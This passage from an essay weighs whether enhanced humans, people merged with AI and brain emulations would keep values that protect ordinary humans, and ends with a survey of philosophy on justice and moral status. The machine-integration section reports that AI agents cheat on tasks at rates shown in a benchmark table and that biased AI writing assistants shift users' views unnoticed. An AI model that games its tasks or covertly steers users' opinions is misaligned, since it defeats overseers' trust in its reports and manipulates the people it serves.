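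*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) followed 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. Those with higher intelligence scores at age 10 were much more likely to have liberal attitudes at 30. They were more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women and more trusting of democracy. Education explained part of this link, and occupational class explained none of it. *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment* (Schoon et al., 2010) ran a similar analysis on 8,804 people born in 1958. It found that much the same liberal attitudes tended to go together, but trust in politics was largely separate from them.

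People can easily express a liberal attitude without acting on it, so behaviour may be more revealing. Gale, Deary and colleagues (2007), in *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood*, used the 1970 group to study people who had given up meat. Of 8,170 people, 366 (4.5%) said at age 30 that they were vegetarian, though a third of these ate fish or chicken. Each extra 15 points of childhood IQ raised the odds of being vegetarian by 38%, or by 20% after adjustment for sex, class and education. The nine vegans had scored almost ten points lower than the other vegetarians, but nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The interviewers did not ask why people ate as they did, so some of the vegetarians may have been thinking of their health rather than of animals.

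If the odds of being vegetarian kept rising at the same rate up to seven standard deviations above the mean, the level Benson-Tilsen has in mind, about 31% of such people would be vegetarian on the unadjusted figure and about 14% on the adjusted one. There is no good reason to trust the trend that far, but even if it held, most of these people would still eat meat.

Family background could explain much of this, since clever children often have educated parents who pass on their opinions. Comparing siblings removes much of that problem. In the families that Edwards and colleagues studied, 15 extra IQ points went with a shift to the left of 0.35 standard deviations across the whole sample and 0.26 between siblings, so most of the link remained. They also cite a Swedish study of about 700 siblings with a similar result.

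The link is stronger for some political views than for others. Edwards and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.30 between intelligence and authoritarianism, and another that found a correlation of 0.07 between intelligence and conservative views on economics. So there is better evidence that clever people dislike harsh authority than that they want to share their money, which fits what Fisman's team found at Yale. Ordinary humans who depended on the enhanced would need them both to dislike harsh authority and to be willing to share. Clever people aren't always tolerant, either. In two national surveys covering 9,035 Americans, people with higher cognitive ability were more hostile than others to groups on the opposite side of politics.

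Newer work suggests that reflection does not fully explain the liberal attitudes. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, describes a study by Joshua Isen and colleagues, who followed 2,769 young people from the American Midwest from age 17 to 29. At 17, intelligence was unrelated to how traditional their views were. Those who went to college then became less traditional, and the most intelligent changed the most. Among those who never went, intelligence made no difference to how their views developed.

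Clever people who skipped college didn't become more liberal, which suggests that thinking harder isn't enough to cause the change. Isen's team suggests that the brightest students absorb their professors' teaching most thoroughly. They say it's also possible that clever people are better at noticing which opinions carry prestige. The study can't prove that college caused the change, because people who don't go also tend to marry and have children earlier, which might make them more traditional.

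But if either explanation is right, intelligence makes people better at picking up the values around them, and enhanced people's values would depend heavily on who taught them. A brilliant student at a university that taught contempt for ordinary people might absorb that contempt just as thoroughly. And if ordinary teachers couldn't reach very unusual minds, as Benson-Tilsen fears, enhanced people might learn most of their values from one another.

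All these studies compare people within the normal range of intelligence, and those that track children stop when the participants are about 30. They give some reason to expect moderately enhanced people to have recognisable values, but almost no basis for predicting the values of someone who has spent 150 years thinking with a mind unlike any that has existed.

The online essay *human intelligence may be alignment-limited* offers a speculative reason to expect more drift in an enhanced mind's values. It suggests that humans owe their intelligence to a long childhood in which the mind reshapes itself, and that more reshaping carries people further from the goals evolution gave them. Low birth rates and obsessive hobbies might be signs of this. The essay has no data to support the idea, and evolution's goals are a poor standard for human values, since people can prefer a hobby to having more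 children and still care about others.

### Whether self-understanding steadies values

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026) argues that greater intelligence would make values steadier. People can observe their own motives to some extent, and they would get better at this as they became more intelligent and learned more about the brain. Someone whose concern for others was fading might notice and do something about it. The essay is mainly about people with brain implants, but the argument would apply to anyone whose intelligence had been increased.

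The writer accepts that most people today are bad at keeping their values steady, especially when they have just become powerful. Some ways of going wrong would be self-limiting. The essay describes an epilepsy patient who neglected all her obligations to keep pressing a button that gave her erotic pleasure through an electrode in her brain. An enhanced person with a habit like that would not be much of a threat. Changes that leave someone fully capable, such as losing empathy for people outside their own group, are more dangerous. The writer thinks a cleverer group could use evolutionary psychology to resist such changes, and would also pick candidates with a long record of helping others.

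This argument assumes that people who understand their own motives will want to keep the kind ones, but they might not. Someone who came to see their pity for strangers as an accident of evolution could decide to get rid of it, and would have better tools for doing so than anyone has now. "Value stability" also has an unusual meaning in this argument, roughly a tendency to use great power to secure a long period in which humanity can work out what it wants with little interference. A person could have steady values without having that aim.

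A commenter on the essay pointed out that an enhanced being could remain kind in general and still endanger ordinary humans, because it might have no commitment to the people who already exist. Its kindness could develop into a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. It might then decide that the matter and energy in existing people would be better used for something else, such as creating new and happier beings. The commenter would therefore look for candidates who had kept promises to their own detriment when they expected no reward.

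The writer replied that a being whose kindness had grown along with its intelligence probably wouldn't kill people to reuse their atoms, because that would be unkind. But the writer admitted having no principled way to select people with the right kind of commitment. The reply is more convincing about killing than about neglect, since a kind being could still put new beings first, as the impartial beings did when they gave the reservoir to the emulations.

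The commenter compares the commitment ordinary humans would need from enhanced people to that of partners who stay in love while both of them change. Many couples manage this, which is encouraging, but they grow together. An enhanced person would be growing alone, and would have to go on caring about people who could no longer keep up with their work or conversation. The pianist who still plays duets every Sunday does this for a sister she has known all her life, but the hundred thousand enhanced people in the imaginary country would have to do it for almost ten million others, most of whom they had never met.

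## The values of people joined to machines

The changes described so far would all happen inside a person's brain, but a machine-integrated person would do part of their thinking on a connected computer or AI system that a company had built and could update. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both argued that joining with AI this way is humans' best chance of keeping up with it. But a machine that did most of a person's thinking might also determine much of what that person wanted.

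### The proposal to merge

Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. The following year he warned that people who didn't connect their brains to technology might end up "effectively useless, or like a pet" (Forlini, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, 2026). By 2018 he was calling Neuralink's ultimate goal a "long-term symbiosis" with AI (Axios, *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI*, 2019). Neuralink promises to restore autonomy to patients today and "unlock human potential tomorrow".

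Musk's argument is mostly about speed. People get information out of their heads at a few bits per second, whereas AI systems can exchange terabits, so he thinks an AI system would get bored waiting for a human to finish. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying, "It's like talking to a tree." He guesses in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* that implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. He also hopes for a "democratization of intelligence" (Axios, *Elon Musk*), so that nobody has a monopoly on it.

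Altman worries more about conflict. In his 2017 post *The Merge*, he reasons that two species will clash if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He would rather have a single team whose members all care about one another. Merging, in his view, might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks it has already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds affect how they feel. He also admits that he finds it very hard to resist the algorithms' influence, which is an odd admission in an argument for merging. His recent language is milder. The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting "tools to augment and elevate people".

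Merging with AI would put only the people who merged on the same team. In the imaginary country, the hundred thousand might merge while the other 9.9 million couldn't afford it or didn't want the operation. Musk says direct communication between brains would work only between people with implants, so those who merged would have a reason to talk mainly to one another.

Current devices are far from any of this. Forlini reports that in November 2026 about 26 people, all severely disabled, were using Neuralink's implant, and that no brain implant was on the US market. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, whose results could support a later application to sell the device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this is not approval of the implant. Musk had promised "high-volume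 production" in 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. Benson-Tilsen thinks a large effect on problem-solving would take about a thousand times as many connections as the implant's 1,024 electrodes.

Altman co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. It hopes to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect, then read the brain with ultrasound. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that most of the technology doesn't yet exist in usable form, and that co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

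### A growing machine share

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Arbaugh can plan a chess move and then move the cursor by thinking about where it should go. The implant is a tool, because Arbaugh decides what he wants and the machine only carries it out. A machine that acted as an adviser would also affect what he wanted, perhaps by persuading him that chess was a waste of time. A machine with goals of its own would pursue them whether or not he shared them. A tool can become an adviser without any change to its design if its user starts asking it different questions.

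Suppose an official who allocates a reservoir's water has an implant linked to an AI system. Her job requires 100 decisions a week about who gets how much, and at first the AI makes ten of them. It works out when to run the pumps so that the farmers' canals never fall below the level she has chosen. If it makes a mistake, a canal runs dry and a farmer calls her. At this stage, her values guide what she and the AI do together.

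A few years later, the machine forms half of her decisions and prepares the rest. It reads and ranks every application and gives her the arguments for each, and she still chooses from the list it makes. She has come to believe that small farms waste a lot of water and deserve less of it. She may have learned something true from the machine, or it may have put the evidence against small farms at the top of her list every morning because its developer trained it on the records of large ones.

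Eventually the machine forms 99% of her decisions. She also has many more decisions to make, because she can now set a separate water price for every field and every bank of computers. With 10,000 decisions in a 40-hour week, she has about 14 seconds for each, and she approves nearly all of them.

Suppose that she would reject 5% of the machine's decisions if she had time to study them. When the machine forms 10% of the decisions made in her name, she catches four in five of the bad ones, so one in a thousand of all her decisions goes against her values. When it forms 99%, she catches only one in five, so about 40 in a thousand do, although the machine is no worse than before. If its mistakes all favour the computers, the farmers will steadily lose water even though a human approved every change.

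She now seldom disagrees with the machine, but this may be because she has learned its values rather than because it has learned hers. Each month, she could decide a random sample of cases without its help and compare her decisions with the machine's. This would show how far its decisions had moved away from hers, but not how much her own judgment had changed. To measure that, she would need a record of how she had decided similar cases before the operation.

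Some developers hope to go further. Matt Angle, who heads the implant company Paradromics, told Forlini that implants could eventually detect what people want before they are aware of it. A device might identify what a hungry person wanted to eat and order it. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI similarly looks forward to AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. When a machine acts on a wish that a person hasn't yet formed, the person can't check its choice against what they wanted. Most people would probably eat the meal it ordered and conclude that they had wanted it.

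Her approval would still give her some protection, because she could refuse anything she recognised as wrong, such as an order to cut off a village. It would protect her much less against thousands of small decisions that each looked reasonable.

### What implants have done to patients

The closest thing to direct evidence about people joined to machines comes from patients with brain implants. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients who had undergone it. Some felt estranged from themselves afterwards, though patients differed considerably and some had already felt this way because of the disease. Gilbert and two other colleagues later cautioned that ethicists had made large claims about stimulation and personality based on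 few first-hand studies.

Stimulation acts on the brain directly, so any change it causes resembles the side effects of a drug. A second study by Gilbert's team, *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to the water official's case. The team interviewed six people with epilepsy whose implants monitored their brain activity and warned them when a seizure was likely. Although the device only gave advice, some patients gained confidence and a stronger sense of control, while others were distressed and felt they had lost control.

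In a study of six patients with implants, one woman came to regard her device as part of who she was. After the company ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant, and she grieved for the person she had been with it. The study was very small, and nobody measured whether the patients came to care more or less about other people, so it is evidence about the sense of self and not about values. It does suggest that a person joined to a machine might put up with a lot from the company that maintained it.

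### How AI assistants move opinions

Researchers have better evidence about how advice affects opinions, which they can study without surgery. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant, set up to favour one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences. People with the assistant argued its side more often, and their answers in a later survey leaned the same way. Most of them didn't notice that the assistant favoured one side.

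Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to other political issues in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The live suggestions had more effect than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text, and warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, didn't reduce the shift in attitudes. Staying alert may therefore not be enough to protect the water official.

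These experiments measured opinions soon after a single task, so they can't show what years with an adviser would do. But *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that people who named a conspiracy theory they believed came to believe it about 20% less after a short conversation with an AI system, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The system mainly used facts and arguments, so most of these people had presumably learned something, and their values may not have changed.

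Attitudes to policy mix beliefs and values. Someone who turns against small farms may have new beliefs about wasted water or may just care less about small farmers, and no experiment so far separates these well. But a person whose beliefs all come from one adviser can serve that adviser's goals without any change in their own values. The official could still want every family to thrive while acting on false beliefs about which families were in trouble.

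### What the machine part might want

Whether an AI system has values of its own is disputed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such values by asking language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs. They found that larger models' preferences fitted a single scale of value better and were less likely to be circular, as the traveller's are in Omohundro's example. Some of the implied values were unpleasant, such as placing different values on the lives of people from different countries and, in some cases, ranking AI systems above humans.

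Later work casts doubt on these results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences models express can change substantially with the format of the question, and a preference that depends on format is hardly a value. The models in both studies are also far less capable than those of late 2026, and choosing between imaginary outcomes is different from acting.

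An AI's behaviour indicates more directly what a person joined to it would be getting. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, December 2026) compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
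| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An agent can cheat without a hidden purpose, since training may have rewarded it for appearing to finish the job. Cheating rates might also be quite different for water permits. But the best and worst models differ greatly, and the rates for Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight. If the official switched to a cheaper subscription, her conduct could suddenly become much less honest without any change in the biological part of her mind.

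Developers can evidently make some models behave far better than others. This is encouraging, but it also means their choices would strongly affect how a joined person behaves. Altman observes that algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to, in ways that nobody could work out. A person joined to such a system could serve the company's goals instead of their own, and so could someone who sent an AI agent to negotiate for them.

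### Whether a slow human part can steer

The online essay *We have to Upgrade* argues that humans have no good future unless they become superintelligent. Its author guessed that humans would lose control of AI in about six years, but that upgrading humans would take about 15. One commenter objected that brain implants would let people keep up for only a few weeks or months after AI reached human level. The commenter expected AI to keep improving while brains stayed much the same, so people with implants would become "basically AI systems".

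The commenter disagrees with Musk and thinks the bottleneck is how fast humans think, so a faster connection would help little. If the AI alone could set water prices in a thousandth of a second, waiting 14 seconds for the official would only delay it. A rival district that dropped the human check would get more done. The official's employers would then have a reason to let the machine's decisions take effect unless she objected, and later to stop asking her.

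Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts the limit into a formula. Let B be the brain's capacity to process information, and F the flow of information between brain and machine that a decision requires. The capacity for genuine consent, g, increases with both, but the brain has to handle the flow, so F can't exceed B:

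g(B, F) ≤ g(B, B)

The formula doesn't include the machine's power, so a stronger machine can't raise the limit. As a remedy, Kitamura proposes attaching lab-grown brain tissue, which would increase B but might change who the person is. In the model, AI also grows exponentially, so doubling the limit would gain only the time AI takes to double once.

Most of this follows from the assumption that any processing that determines whether consent is valid must happen in the brain. People don't usually apply such a strict standard. A patient can give valid consent to an operation while relying on a surgeon's judgement, provided the surgeon is honest and acting in the patient's interest.

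The usual reply to the speed objection is that the human part only needs to set the direction. *We have to Upgrade* suggests that humans could become part of a much larger machine mind, with a role something like that of the amygdala, a small brain region involved in fear and other emotions. Choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes only ten bits of information, which a person could supply in a few seconds even at the speed Musk complains about.

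This reply is right that a choice requires little information. But the official also has to know what the plans would do, and the machine writes both the plans and their descriptions. And most people's values don't fit into a short instruction. "Share the water fairly" leaves open whether a farm that has used the river for a century should come before a new hospital, and the machine would settle thousands of such questions for her. The comparison with the amygdala is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people often use their reasoning to get around their emotions, as when a nervous flyer takes a pill in order to board the plane.

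Much therefore depends on whether the machine is trying to do what the person wants. If it is, she can steer it despite being slower, but she may not need an implant because, as the same commenter points out, a helpful AI would understand her speech very well. If it isn't, a connection that can write to her brain gives it a new way to change her mind, and the commenter says that nobody should give such access to an AI they don't trust. This means merging can't replace making AI systems trustworthy, though it might add something once they are.

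### Drift in brain emulations

An emulation would have no separate machine part containing a developer's goals. Its values could still diverge from the original person's through copying errors, later editing, and selection among copies. These claims are untested because no one has yet emulated a person.

Random errors in a brain emulation might do little harm, since losing a few scattered neurons doesn't usually change what someone cares about. A systematic error would be worse. Some of the slow, poorly understood processes in neurons may affect mood and attachment, and if programmers got one of them slightly wrong, every copy of the emulation would have the same fault. The emulation might pass tests of memory and mathematics but feel little when its daughter called. Its family might notice, but a company that wanted it to work as an engineer might not test for it.

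Editing could do more, because software is easier to alter than a brain. Suppose an emulation makes a hundred small changes to itself to work better, and each one happens to reduce its concern for strangers by 1%. It would hardly notice any single change, but after all hundred it would have only about 37% of its original concern. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals offers limited reassurance, because the version that approves each edit has already been changed by the earlier ones. This could also happen quickly, since an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a century in about five weeks.

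Selection could change the values of a whole population without changing any individual's mind. Copies of an emulation start out identical, but errors, edits and different experiences would soon make them differ. Suppose one copy in a hundred doesn't mind working without rest and never asks to see its family, so owners copy this type 10% more often than the others in each round. It would make up half the population after about 48 rounds and 99% after about 97, or roughly eight years at one round a month. Owners could cause this shift just by preferring workers who complain less, without wanting emulations to be indifferent to their families.

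Emulations would have one protection that biological people lack. Someone could store the first copy, wake it occasionally and ask what it thought of its descendants. It would judge them by the values they started with, which the water official can't do once her own have shifted. But it would know much less than they did, and might struggle to tell whether they had betrayed its values or understood them better.

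## What enhanced beings would owe ordinary humans

Enhanced people who kept human values would presumably keep human morality too, and some would want to know what they owed to people much weaker than themselves. Philosophers have given several answers, not all of which favour the weak.

Suppose an infection reaches the imaginary country. A 40-year-old farmer and an enhanced engineer of the same age both catch it, and the farmer has bought the last dose of the only cure. Whoever goes without it will die. With it, the farmer could expect to live to 80, and the engineer to 200. The engineer is strong enough to take the dose from her, and nobody could punish him for it. But he is conscientious, and he wants to know whether taking it would be wrong.

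### Justice between unequals

Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never make humans suffer for mistreating it. He thought humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. By this reasoning, if the farmer were in their position, the dose would not be hers. The engineer might leave it alone out of kindness, but taking it would not violate any right of hers.

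Hume reached this conclusion by asking when rules about property are useful. People with unlimited food and clothing would have no need of them, and neither would people who cared about everyone else as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, the survivors grab whatever might save them, no matter who owns it. The rules are useful only between these extremes, and Hume thought they bind people only where they are useful. His argument about the weak creatures has four steps:

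1. Rules of justice bind people only where following them is useful to society.
2. Following them towards a group is useful only if the group could cause trouble when others broke them.
3. The creatures could never cause trouble.
4. So the rules of justice don't bind anyone who deals with the creatures.

The second step is the premise that justice needs rough equality of power. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, lists it as a further condition for justice, alongside moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. Each side must be able to hurt the other enough to make restraint worthwhile, even if one is stronger. Enhancement could take that ability away from ordinary humans. Zagorac cites Brian Barry's comment that humans would be in the creatures' position if they met a species with much more advanced technology. Barry thought that, on Hume's principles,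 justice would then lapse even among the humans. That seems too strong, because farmers would still gain from agreeing who could draw water on which day, as long as the stronger species left them some.

Whether justice requires rough equality depends on whose benefit counts. The farmers would benefit greatly if enhanced people respected their property, so this respect is useless to society only if society doesn't include the farmers. Hume does exclude weak creatures, on the grounds that a relationship of command and obedience isn't a society. But this excludes them because they are weak, and whether weakness should exclude them is the point in dispute.

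Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that people can benefit from rules they had no part in making, as children do when laws give them rights. She thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that he is warning the weak not to depend on the rules of the strong for protection, rather than permitting the strong to leave them unprotected.

Children have advantages that ordinary humans would lack, since adults love them and they soon grow up. Hume's remarks about women are a closer comparison. He says men acting together are strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but women can usually break up the alliance by winning over individual men. The first enhanced people would have ordinary parents, siblings and friends, and many of them would insist on rights for these people, as the pianist presumably would for her sister. After four or five generations, though, perhaps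 few enhanced people would know any ordinary humans.

If justice didn't protect ordinary humans, they would have to rely on the humanity that Hume thought still applied. Another of his examples suggests that this protection is unreliable. He says Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves as far above Native Americans as humans are above animals, and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. Zagorac concludes that Hume's humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow", meaning that people can pity anyone but mostly help those close to them.

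Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads Hume more hopefully. She argues that, in his account, the borders of justice can widen as societies develop. She also thinks his theory of sympathy, on which people pick up the feelings of those around them, implies that any creature living among humans would make its resentment felt to some degree. This would help the farmer only if the engineer still had ordinary empathy. Hume also thought the borders of justice widened as societies dealt with each other for "mutual convenience and advantage", and people with nothing to offer would not benefit from that process.

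### Morality as a bargain

In the 1980s, the philosopher David Gauthier developed the best-known modern version of the idea that morality depends on mutual advantage. On his contractarian theory, moral rules are restraints that self-interested people would rationally accept because each of them gains when everyone accepts them. Two farmers who respect each other's crops are both better off than if each had to guard his own all night. Gauthier accepted that when parties are so unequal that one would gain more from coercing the other than from cooperating, the stronger has no reason under his theory to hold back. On this view, the engineer has no reason to leave the dose alone if the farmer can neither help him nor harm him.

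The main strength of this theory is that it can give even selfish beings a reason to behave well. It would apply to an AI system that felt nothing for anyone, provided that ordinary humans still had something it needed, and enough of it to bargain with. Without that bargaining power, a contractarian has no argument to offer the engineer.

Martha Nussbaum, whose criticism Limongi discusses, thinks the social contract tradition from Thomas Hobbes to John Rawls goes wrong by starting from an agreement between equals, which leaves out animals, people with severe disabilities and nations without resources. Most people believe it would be unjust, not merely unkind, to rob a severely disabled man who could never retaliate and had nothing to offer in return. If they are right, justice doesn't require rough equality of power, and the farmer's weakness doesn't cancel her right to the dose.

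Nussbaum's objection is convincing about what the strong owe the weak, but it gives no motive to a being that doesn't already care about justice. Gauthier's theory would have been useful there. The engineer does care about justice, so he still needs to know whether he and the farmer count equally.

### Whether all persons count equally

A being has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) notes that people usually assume all ordinary adults have it to the same degree. If status is what matters, the engineer's duties to the farmer depend on what kind of being she is, not on what she could do to him.

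Buchanan (2012), in *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, defends equal moral status by treating it as a threshold. On this view, any being that can respond to reasons and answer for its conduct is a person, and being better at this adds nothing to its status. Having the ability greatly changes how others should treat a being, because they have to reason with a person instead of manipulating her, and they need a special justification for coercing her. Buchanan can't see how any increase in the ability, however large, could make a similarly important difference. Some people already reason far better than others, and few would say that their lives therefore matter more.

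On the threshold view, the engineer must leave the dose with the farmer, who owns it. If it belonged to a hospital instead, the engineer and the farmer would have equal claims to it, and the doctors might toss a coin.

Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, replies that the equality of existing humans is consistent with two kinds of threshold. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in a being's abilities can raise its status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to the entry requirements for classes at a language school. Two students in the intermediate Spanish class may differ considerably in ability, but either could move up to the advanced class by improving enough. Similarly, all humans may have equal moral status only because nobody has yet improved enough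 to reach a higher one.

*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray 2020) supports weak thresholds with an argument from the philosopher Stan Husi. If losing enough rationality would greatly lower a being's status, Husi finds it implausible that gaining any amount would never raise it. But with many thresholds, falling short matters and exceeding them doesn't. A bridge that is too short won't get anyone across a river, but making it twice as long as the river is wide won't get anyone further across. Buchanan needs to show that moral status works this way, and Agar needs to show that gains past the threshold can still raise it, as they do in learning Spanish.

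### Whether post-persons are possible

A post-person is a hypothetical being whose moral status is higher than that of a person. The philosopher David DeGrazia, to whom Buchanan was replying, imagines what such beings might be like in the year 2145. Genetic modification has given them much better memories and self-knowledge than ordinary humans, and most of them speak 10 to 12 languages. They are impartial whenever morality requires it. Weakness of will is so rare among them that they treat it as a psychological disorder. DeGrazia's argument runs roughly as follows:

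1. Most people think persons have higher moral status than animals because persons can reason and answer for their conduct.
2. These abilities come in degrees. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable for biting a family friend, and a small child for hitting other children.
3. So if persons outrank dogs, a large enough difference in degree can justify a difference in status.
4. Genetic enhancement could in principle produce beings whose abilities exceed those of ordinary persons by a similarly large amount.
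5. So if persons outrank dogs, those beings would outrank persons.

The conclusion is conditional, and DeGrazia leans towards avoiding it by denying that persons have higher moral status than dogs. Buchanan rejects the argument earlier, at its third step. He thinks beings that respond to reasons differ clearly from those that don't, despite some borderline cases, and the dog example doesn't persuade him. He also thinks DeGrazia must either say where the higher threshold lies or give up thresholds, in which case moral status would vary with every difference in reasoning ability, including differences between existing people.

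McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suggests what might lie beyond a higher threshold. He suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same abilities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged from improvements to abilities animals already had, and further improvements might produce something equally new. One of his examples is a being that can experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view, which would serve a moral agent better than empathy does. McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea that nothing could rank above humans "too congenial to be true".

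He is right that people would like to believe this whether or not it was true. But his example of a being that could feel everyone's pain doesn't clearly support a higher status. Such a being would be very good at knowing what it owed to others, but others wouldn't necessarily owe it more, just as a compassionate nurse has no stronger right to life than a cold one.

Agar doesn't think humans could describe the crucial ability at all. In *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* (2012), he argues that ordinary persons can't understand the criteria for a status above their own. If they really understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person, they could do that reasoning and would be post-persons themselves. He therefore relies on an argument by induction:

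1. People recognise three levels of moral status, which belong to rocks (with a status of zero), sentient animals and persons.
2. The abilities that make up practical reasoning have no upper limit.
3. Three levels fall within the range of abilities people know about, so the unlimited range above probably contains at least one more.

Agar compares this to the argument that intelligent life probably exists elsewhere because it evolved on Earth. He considers his argument stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

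But rocks, rabbits and persons don't form an obvious series. A rabbit has higher status than a rock because it can suffer, not because it reasons better. Only the step from rabbits to persons could depend on reasoning, which leaves Agar with one case to generalize from. Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, rejects Agar's conclusion for a related reason. Hauskeller thinks "moral status" is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. Rocks have no status because nothing anyone does to them affects them. If that is right, people couldn't predict a higher status from the existing ones. They would have to find out what a particular enhanced being could suffer, enjoy or lose, and then decide what moral difference that made.

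Agar also thinks ordinary humans should defer to enhanced beings about moral status, as long as those beings are sincere. In the same way, he accepts that 0.99 recurring equals 1, though it still seems absurd to him, because mathematicians are better at mathematics than he is. But mathematicians gain nothing from his agreement, and many other people can check the proof. If the engineer told the farmer that he deserved the dose for reasons she could never understand, she could not tell from what he said whether he was right, mistaken or lying.

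### What a higher status would permit

McMahan's account suggests that post-persons might not be much of a threat. Almost nobody thinks that killing an innocent person is always wrong, so he treats a being's moral status as a matter of how much it takes to justify killing it. Suppose people agree that killing one innocent person is permissible if it is the only way to prevent the wrongful killing of about a thousand others. McMahan calls beings whose mental abilities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals "supra-persons". He finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 of them would be enough to justify killing one ordinary person. Justifying the killing of one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

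These numbers are only illustrations, but a status difference of this size would disadvantage ordinary humans very little. It would matter only in enormous emergencies, and the engineer could not kill the farmer just to save himself.

Agar expects ordinary humans to lose much more. He notes that existing differences in status matter all the time, not just in emergencies. People feed carrots to rabbits, and they carry out painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If beings of higher status may sacrifice those of lower status for large benefits, post-persons could sacrifice ordinary humans. Agar calls chances to gain such benefits "supreme opportunities" and thinks post-persons would find many. Scientists use monkeys because monkeys resemble humans, and ordinary humans would resemble post-persons. If the engineer were a post-person, he might be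 entitled to the dose, and other post-persons might have been entitled to kill farmers in trials to develop it.

Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. Any sacrifice they imposed on ordinary humans would be justified, so ordinary humans could not complain about the post-persons, only about whoever had chosen to create beings with such strong claims. He concludes that it is wrong even to risk creating post-persons, because nobody has a duty to create them and the harm to everyone else could be very great.

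What enhanced beings would owe ordinary humans depends largely on why a doctor may not kill one patient in an experiment that would benefit others. One explanation is that patients are persons, who can reason about how to live. They would still be persons if post-persons existed. Agar considers this explanation but thinks a better one is that no one involved has higher moral status than the patient. He thinks the way we treat carrots and monkeys supports his view. But it fits the first explanation equally well, because neither carrots nor monkeys are persons. No one has yet encountered a being with higher moral status than a person, so Agar's examples can't settle which explanation is right.

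Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea of post-persons but rejects Agar's conclusion. They disagree partly about compensation. Agar points out that doctors would offer an expensive new treatment for Parkinson's disease to every human patient before any monkey, even if monkeys had suffered to make it possible. He infers that post-persons would not compensate ordinary humans either. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. He argues that the right comparison is with a world in which humans had always treated monkeys as morality requires, and that monkeys in that world would not clearly be worse off than if humans had never existed.

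Douglas also argues that creating post-persons might be right even if it left ordinary humans worse off. He imagines a world with all the existing animals but no people, and an observer with godlike powers who must decide whether to add people. The animals would suffer, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and Douglas doubts that adding them would be wrong. The lives of post-persons might be richer still, and anyone who became one would gain extra protection from being sacrificed.

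In earlier work, Douglas replied to Buchanan, who doubted both that enhancement could create post-persons and that creating them would harm ordinary humans. Douglas thinks Buchanan's case fails, but he offers another answer to people who fear losing some of their immunity to permissible harm. Even if ordinary humans had less immunity, its overall distribution need not be worse, because other beings could have more.

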